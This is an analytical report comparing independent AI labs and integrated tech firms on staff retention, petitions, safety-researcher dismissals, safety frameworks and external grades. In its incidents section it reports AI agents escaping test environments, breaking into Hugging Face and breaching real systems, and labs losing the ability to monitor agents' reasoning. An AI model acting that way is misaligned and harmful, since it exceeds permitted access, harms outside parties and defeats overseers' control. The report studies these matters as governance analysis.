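Two firms have tried to measure staff movement. The investment firm SignalFire checked whether people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still with the same employer two years later, as TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reported. Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies, and gave its results to Nolan.

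| Developer | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires for each person leaving (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | – |

SignalFire's retention figures do not split by ownership. The top two companies are an independent lab and an integrated firm, and so are the bottom two. DeepMind's contracts may partly explain its 78% retention rate. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepMind was enforcing clauses that barred some researchers from joining competitors for six to 12 months while it continued to pay them. OpenAI retained a smaller share than DeepMind, even though it paid some top researchers more than $10 million a year and made counteroffers to those who wanted to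 leave.

Zeki's ratio of hires to leavers depends on growth as well as loyalty, so the much wider gap it seems to show isn't a measure of loyalty alone. Suppose two companies with equally loyal staff each have 100 researchers and lose 10 in a year. One doubles in size, so it must hire 110 people, or 11 for each leaver. The other grows by 10%, so it hires 20, or two for each leaver.

Zeki's growth rates allow a rough correction. If they applied in the same periods as the ratios, annual departures would equal about 7% of Anthropic's research staff at the start of the year, 21% of OpenAI's and 27% of DeepMind's. DeepMind's growth has probably slowed since 2022, so 27% is probably too high. OpenAI's departure rate again looks closer to DeepMind's than to Anthropic's.

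Even so, DeepMind's position in research hiring has weakened. It now makes about two hires for each person who leaves, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. Its share of research hiring across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Meta's share suggests that not all of them wanted to work at an independent lab.

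Nolan also reported a net loss of specialists in language models and related systems, who made up 19.2% of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6% of its joiners. But at two hires for each departure, about 31 of these specialists would have joined for every 19 who left, so their number would have grown even if their share fell. DeepMind's problem may be that it is losing senior people. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

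Staff gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including higher pay elsewhere, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race and the chance to own shares in a lab before it went public. Fortune (2026) also linked DeepMind's troubles to missed deadlines and burnout. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. All these changes happened in the same few years, so the figures cannot separate their effects.

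### Researchers who start their own companies

Anthropic, the best-known breakaway, was founded by seven former OpenAI employees who said they left to build a company that put safety first from the start, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a similar reason in 2024 for founding Safe Superintelligence, which promised to make a single product and to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

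Other departures from OpenAI fit that explanation less well. Mira Murati, its former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in early 2025. John Schulman and Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI, joined her, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Schulman came after about six months at Anthropic, leaving a company with a strong safety reputation for one that had barely begun.

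Researchers have also left the integrated firms to start companies. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French developer Mistral in 2023, and two DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round at a valuation of $5.1 billion. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to launch Discovery Loop with three colleagues. LeCun wanted to pursue AI that learns how the physical world works, because he doubted that language models could reach human-level intelligence.

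According to Hurd, the most research-minded people left DeepMind because they wanted more freedom, and they took friends with them. Hurd is an outsider, and founders have reason to describe their motives in ways that appeal to recruits and investors. Still, the stated reasons differ somewhat by company. Several people who left OpenAI objected to how it handled risk, while those who left Google and Meta more often seem to have wanted to choose their own research. Investors made both kinds of departure easier by being willing to put a billion dollars into a company with no product.

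### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

The July petition asking for tools to slow AI development is the best available comparison of what staff at different companies will say in public. The copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* gives the same total but no breakdown by company. The AI researcher Andrew Trask made a separate count that evening, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask's numbers were slightly higher for all three companies he counted, as one would expect while people were still signing. The table shows each company's signatories on the saved list as a share of its staff, using the staff numbers Trask took from LinkedIn.

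| Company | Signatories | Share of the list | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – | – |

Google as a whole had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025. Dividing Google's signatories by that number gives a signing rate of 0.1% and makes Anthropic's staff look more than 90 times as likely to sign, when the more reasonable figure is about five times. Most Google employees sell advertising, run data centres or maintain products such as Maps, and would not normally think of themselves as frontier AI developers. The same problem applies to Meta, and no reliable headcount exists for its AI group alone.

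Some of the 191 signatories counted for DeepMind work elsewhere in Google, including in its cloud business, so DeepMind's true rate is probably below 1.9%. The labs' headcounts include many salespeople, which lowers their rates if researchers were more likely to sign. LinkedIn counts also depend on people keeping their profiles up to date. Later, when the list had reached 1,386 names, Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, guessed that 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees had signed. Trask's headcounts would put the share at about 5%, even without counting Meta's staff.

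Employees who signed the petition were sometimes agreeing with their company's leaders rather than dissenting. Axios reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Signing took a little more independence at Google, although two of its AI executives also signed. Some of the comments were bolder. One named Google employee worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely, and an Anthropic employee wrote that safety got only brief attention before the race resumed.

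Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI division was missing from the list. This could be because of Musk's leadership, fear of reprisal, or the organisers having few contacts there.

An earlier letter produced a different ranking. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that in February 2026, employees of both companies urged their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use AI for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. In an early count by Lee (2026), 176 signatories came from Google and 47 from OpenAI. The letter was open to former employees and to people from any part of Google, so the share of staff who signed can't be calculated precisely. But the difference is large enough to show that Google's staff are not generally quieter than OpenAI's. Google's staff have organised against military work since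 at least 2018, when thousands protested against a drone-imaging contract and Google let it lapse. A letter's subject and its organisers' connections may affect the count as much as the company's culture does.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the end of September 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had been looking for the source of a story published on 1 September by the news site The Information, about a technique that supposedly made GPT-6 Astra more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. A week before the firings, OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt,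 an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt was helping METR investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) quotes in full a statement from OpenAI's research leaders, who described a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

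The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, said the company told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests (Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

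Wang, by contrast, said the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work, and she said she had asked the company to remove it almost a year earlier. She told the Journal that she opened the email by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI replied that it had no problem with the access itself.

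Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and companies often have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. The researchers have a reason to play down what they did, and OpenAI has a reason to deny punishing critics.

The dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations. On 8 October the three researchers published a letter asking OpenAI to keep external auditors inside the company, preserve its ability to monitor models and set clear rules for how staff may work with safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations, but Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

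In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was actually fired for taking security concerns to the board.

Integrated firms have had such disputes too. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in December 2020 after an argument over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for allegedly moving confidential files out of the company. Both companies said they had dismissed a critic for breaking information rules, and outsiders could not verify this.

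### Fears inside the labs

Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving AI. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. Other researchers had left or issued warnings in February, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026).

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who knew of internal debates at the two labs. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over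 safety, or thought those executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The report is good evidence that the debate is serious, but it does not reliably show how many employees share these fears. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 people at the two labs, and worried people have more reason to call a reporter. The report also does not cover Google or Meta, whose staff may be less worried because their models were behind for much of the year, or may be less willing to talk.

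### Is it the mission?

Anthropic's high retention and the number of its staff who signed the petition could reflect a stronger sense of purpose, but independence does not seem to be the cause. OpenAI is also independent, yet it keeps fewer of its staff than DeepMind does, and its signing rate was closer to DeepMind's than to Anthropic's.

Selection explains part of Anthropic's lead. People who worry about AI apply to a company known for worrying about it, and some of them come from competitors. If 100 of Anthropic's signatories had moved there from OpenAI, their move would have widened the gap in signing rates by about two-thirds without changing anyone's mind. The rates are 9.6% at Anthropic and 3.2% at OpenAI, but would have been 7.9% and 4.1% had those 100 people stayed at OpenAI. The difference in culture can still be real, since a company may behave differently because of the people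 it attracts. But because selection contributes to that difference, a change of ownership would not reproduce it.

A lab's age matters too. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the people in SignalFire's sample were among its first employees, who tend to be the most committed and to hold the most valuable shares. DeepMind, by then more than ten years old, had also drawn researchers with an ambitious mission in its early years, and it kept much of that appeal for years under Google's ownership. Being young isn't enough by itself, since xAI is younger than Anthropic and had no visible presence on the petition.

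Money is harder to rule out as an explanation for Anthropic's retention, because shares that rise quickly and that staff receive over several years give them a strong reason to stay. But OpenAI's shares also rose enormously, and a third of its staff in SignalFire's sample left within two years, so money cannot be the whole explanation. Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. After Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it had never enforced them.

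Anthropic's stock-market listing will be a better test of whether the mission explains the company's retention, because employees will have less financial reason to stay once they can sell their shares freely. If few leave in 2027, the mission will look like a stronger explanation. If many leave, where they go will matter, because someone who gives up a well-paid job to work for a safety nonprofit may be more committed to the mission than a colleague who stays.

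## Do independent labs and integrated firms differ in safety practice?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards it requires before training or releasing a model. In the latest independent comparison, the two independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored higher than the three integrated firms, but Google DeepMind's score was much closer to OpenAI's than to xAI's. Companies of both kinds have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

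### What the frameworks require

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon, the company must block requests for that help and protect the model from theft before releasing it. The table compares the versions that outside experts reviewed for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies.

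| Developer | Framework | Harm it aims to prevent | What triggers stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) and Frontier Compliance Framework (March 2026) | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage (compliance framework) | Abilities described in words, in two tiers for each danger |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A "High" or "Critical" ability, described in words |
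| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe" harm, with no number | A "Critical Capability Level", with an earlier alert threshold |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Catastrophic outcomes listed for each danger | A "High" or "Critical" risk rating, based partly on test scores |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Test scores, with no specific safeguard attached |

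Anthropic's low figure of 50 deaths comes from the document it wrote to comply with the law. Its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" for much worse events, such as threats to human existence, so the low figure does not make Anthropic the strictest of the five.

A trigger described in words leaves room for judgement. OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, with little or no human help, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. In August 2026 the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. On 1 September,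 OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the company's first to get that rating. It began releasing Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, so a Critical rating adds conditions to a release without ruling it out.

Outsiders can check test-score thresholds more easily than qualitative rules, but either kind of limit helps only if crossing it triggers a safeguard. Meta's framework gives score thresholds for hacking but none for chemical and biological weapons. xAI set numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but no procedure links a breach of those limits to a release decision.

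The institute also asked companies how much of their framework they had put into practice. Google said it had implemented all of it, Anthropic and Meta said most of it, and OpenAI said the work was still in progress. Nobody outside the companies has checked these answers, and a company with modest rules can finish implementing them sooner.

### Rules that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a Critical model if another lab had already released a similar one. Under the conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger.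 It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective.

There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If criminals can already get hacking help from a competitor's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents few attacks by refusing the same requests, and it loses legitimate customers who need the same abilities. But a second unprotected model can still do harm. If the competitor later added safeguards, for example, criminals could switch to OpenAI's model.

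The larger problem is that one careless company can lower everyone's standards. If xAI released a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI could relax its rules in response, and a third developer could cite both to justify relaxing its own. One of the index's reviewers thought all the developers shared this weakness, because none has to apply its rules strictly when competitors do not.

Conditional rules can also support restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because the other would respond to any cheating. But this works only if the careless firm loses something when others copy it. A developer that already ignores the danger may not mind if OpenAI does the same.

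### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3, published on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act on safety. The third was that no single company could provide some of the safeguards its most capable future models would need. It cited a RAND report that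 called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

According to Semafor, an executive gave TIME a more directly competitive reason, saying it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise to pause, the competitive one matters most. The others show that the old policy would have been hard to follow, but a promise to pause is meant for cases where a company cannot build the safeguards it needs. Dropping the promise makes sense only if a pause by Anthropic would have done little good because less careful companies would have kept going.

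The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a roadmap of public, non-binding safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argued that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep promises it would not follow in practice. But GovAI worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that walking back a promise harms a company even when it has good reasons, because people who trusted that promise have less reason to trust the next one.

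*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends the change. Its author worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and wrote that one original goal was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A roadmap with dates can still create some of that urgency.

So far the new system has been better at producing information than at imposing discipline. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September so that it could work on broader security improvements first. METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February risk report on AI speeding up AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR criticised the sample size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on.

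The next risk report, in August, ran to 186 pages. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the filters against known chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders might never have learned of the gap without these reports. But when Anthropic misses a roadmap goal, it only has to explain why and does not have to stop training. It later delayed a training run for security reasons, though no pledge required it to.

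### System cards and outside tests

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its abilities, tests and safeguards. In 2025, three companies published some of their cards late. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model's release in March, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. OpenAI published the card for its "deep research" tool about three weeks late, and it issued none for GPT-4.1, which it did not consider a frontier model. Anthropic published its cards at the same time as its main models. OpenAI and xAI were both independent at the time, as SpaceX had not yet bought xAI.

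Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The contents of a model card are therefore now a better guide to safety practice than its timing. The index's reviewers thought Google's cards were slightly less detailed than OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Google also told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the card. The changes may have been harmless, but readers of the card could not have known about them. Anthropic and Meta said they had released the same version they tested.

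The companies also give outside testers different kinds of access. OpenAI and Meta provided models that they had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Google provided its normal model with the filters turned off. If a tester asks the normal model how to make a nerve agent, it may refuse, so the tester learns little about what a criminal could get from it after breaking its safeguards.

OpenAI had the widest range of outside testers, according to the index, whereas one reviewer criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit and few outside tests. On outside testing, OpenAI is closer to Google than to Anthropic. Both OpenAI and Google have the final say over what their own cards include about outside tests, though OpenAI has let some testers, including METR, publish separately.

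OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after many employees were already using the model. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that an unreleased model can also do damage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said that each model must now pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. It also trains frontier models without live internet access.

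OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised outsiders deeper access. In September OpenAI published principles for audits that are not tied to a particular release, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026). Auditors would check the company's evidence that a model is safe, try to break its safeguards, review its tests for dangerous abilities and investigate serious incidents. OpenAI was discussing pilot projects with several organisations. Anthropic has promised to admit evaluators from several organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

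### How much computing power goes to safety?

Of the five, only Anthropic is known to have published the share of its research compute that goes to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported a share of 6% for 13 to 20 July 2026. The figure excludes compute used to serve customers.

*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, reports that Anthropic called its figure for safety's share of research compute conservative because it counted work as capability research when it helped safety and capability equally. If such work used another 10% of research compute, splitting it evenly between the two categories would raise safety's share from 6% to 11% without any change in what the researchers did.

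Reports differ on what the accompanying figure of 12% measures. Reuters described it as safety's share of the research that AI did by itself. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* also applied it to safety, giving a range of 6% to 12% depending on the type of research. EconoTimes described the 12% as AI-led research's share of all research compute. The 6% is the more reliable figure, though it covers only one week.

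Safety's 6% share is a substantial amount of money. If half of the $9.8 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter went to AI research, 6% of that half would be about $290 million. This excludes the salaries of safety researchers, who may do valuable work with little computing.

OpenAI's closest figure to Anthropic's 6% is the overhead of its new monitoring, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts at about 20% of compute. If a job that once needed 100 units of compute now needs 120, monitoring takes a sixth of the total. OpenAI's figure covers monitoring models while they run, whereas Anthropic's is a share of research, so the two companies could make the same effort and still publish very different numbers.

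In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

Staff numbers are also hard to compare. When the institute asked companies how many technical safety staff they had, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcounts. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team, which assessed catastrophic risks, still existed.

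Both kinds of developer have a reason to spend too little on safety research. Trout points out that this research costs money up front and that much of the benefit goes to competitors. Suppose a new safety method costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $6 million to each of three developers. Together they would gain $18 million, but none would pay for it alone.

### Grades from outside experts

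For the July 2026 index, seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies. They looked at 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and the companies' survey answers. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the overall score is the average across the six areas.

| Developer | Kind | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety framework | Risk assessment |
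|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | 2.66 | C+ | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Independent | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Integrated | 2.01 | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | Integrated | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ |
| Z.ai | Independent | 0.88 | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Integrated | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | Integrated since February 2026 | 0.65 | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | Independent | 0.47 | F | F | F |
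| Mistral | Independent | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The index's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C. The C is more consistent with the other grades. Anthropic received a C+ with a score of 2.66, just below the 2.7 needed for a B−, so the institute seems to round down. Rounding down would give OpenAI a C, since its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

Ownership makes almost no difference across the nine companies. The five independent labs average 1.32 points and the four integrated firms 1.21. Scores vary far more within each group, with Anthropic and Mistral 2.33 points apart and Google DeepMind and xAI 1.36 apart. Location matters more than ownership, since the five American companies average 1.78 and the other four 0.64.

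Among the American companies, the independent labs' lead over the integrated firms depends heavily on how xAI is classified. With xAI counted as an integrated firm, the labs average 2.47 and the integrated firms 1.33. But xAI's framework dates from August 2025, six months before SpaceX bought it, so an independent lab wrote its weak rules. Counting xAI as independent changes the averages to 1.86 for the labs and 1.67 for the integrated firms, which cuts the gap from 1.14 points to about 0.2. The three leading companies also all earned a C+ for risk assessment, which covers how they test their models.

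The grades have other weaknesses. The institute cannot verify what companies report, and a company that does good work without disclosing it will score badly. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which only five of the nine did. xAI had answered every earlier survey but skipped this one, which may have contributed to its fall from fourth place to seventh. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, though a careful company could disagree with that call.

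Fortune (2025) reported in December that the same three companies led the previous edition, with grades of C+ or C. SaferAI, another nonprofit, also rates companies' frameworks, but the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two would not be fully independent.

### The 2026 incidents

The index's evidence ends just before the year's most serious disclosures. In July OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that Anthropic then found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. Besides its two-week training pause, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning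 behaviour and said it would publish such reports regularly.

These incidents happened at independent labs, but integrated firms have had safety failures too. Alibaba reported an AI agent that acted without permission, and the index's reviewers thought the company had handled the problem properly. Meta's best-documented failures concern its products, including chatbots that acted as sexual companions. The reviewers also cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. OpenAI and Google both face lawsuits over users' deaths.

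The number of incidents a company discloses depends on how many happen, how many it notices and how many it chooses to report. Suppose one lab has ten incidents, notices eight and reports all eight, while another has twenty, notices five and reports two. The second lab would report a quarter as many incidents as the first despite having twice as many.

Better detection explains part of the rise in 2026. Anthropic reported its breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the Hugging Face incident through its improved monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration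 error, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. METR has since reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

Incidents have probably also become more common, because companies now run far more agents and those agents are more capable. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. It screened more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. Most of these were probably minor, and some may have been false alarms. If every developer published this rate, using the same definition of a blocked action, outsiders could compare companies much better than by counting announcements.

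For now, OpenAI's and Anthropic's longer lists of incidents are weak evidence that their models are more dangerous than Google's or Meta's. A company that reports no incidents may have had none, missed them or kept them private.

### Did Anthropic's example raise standards?

Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on other companies following one company's good example. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later copied its filters against biological weapons.

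The dates partly support this. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google followed in May 2024, before either California's law or the European Union's code of practice existed. But Anthropic's example was not the only influence, because METR had been promoting the idea to developers since 2023 and governments were pressing for safety policies. Google's framework came out days before a summit in Seoul where companies promised governments they would publish such documents. Meta and xAI published their first versions in February 2025, when the promised documents were due.

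Safety frameworks were common by 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one that year. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features the frameworks shared. The frameworks remained, but by mid-2026 two independent labs (Anthropic and OpenAI) and two integrated firms (Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped their promises to halt, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

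Regulation explains this pattern better than companies following each other's example. The new laws require large developers to publish a framework, and all five have one. The laws do not require a company to pause based on whether its competitors are ahead or behind on safety, and companies have retreated from that promise. Anthropic's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion also closely match the definition of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois law.

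OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is an even clearer case. In April 2025 it dropped the topic from its main framework and said it would handle such risks through its terms of service. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices align with California's law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). This document covers harmful manipulation. The European code treats manipulation as a serious risk, so OpenAI probably restored the topic because of regulation.

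Imitation still seems to influence safety practice where the law sets no requirements. Days after Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI published its principles for audits, and Ghaffary reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also favoured independent evaluators. In October OpenAI reorganised its model behaviour guidelines around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted the resemblance to Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude. But Anthropic does not always go first. OpenAI announced its regular reports on unexpected behaviour one day before Anthropic published its measurements, and the Hugging Face break-in had put pressure on both companies.

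Integrated firms write such guidelines too. In September, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For example, an agent that lacks the password to a database it needs should report the problem and not look for another way in. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code covers how models should behave but does not set out when Microsoft must delay a model.

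Anthropic no longer relies only on setting an example. Its public benefit report lists making AI safety a universal practice "backstopped by law" as one of its goals (Anthropic, 2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argues that laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices are no longer enough, and that governments need to play a larger role. The voluntary White House accord did not meet that need.

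## Who can put safety before profit in each kind of company?

Where the law does not require a developer to hold back a dangerous model, whoever controls the company decides whether to release it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the charter states a public purpose and a separate body chooses most or all of the directors. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have no such purpose in their charters, and their founders hold most of the votes. In both kinds of company, shareholders can do little to stop a leader from delaying a model, but it is much harder for anyone to force a delay on a leader who doesn't want one.

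### What directors owe shareholders

The two main duties of directors of an ordinary US company are to inform themselves before they decide and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders before their own. Courts seldom overrule a decision that meets both duties. Alphabet's directors could therefore delay a Gemini model for safety and argue that a scandal would cost shareholders more in the long run.

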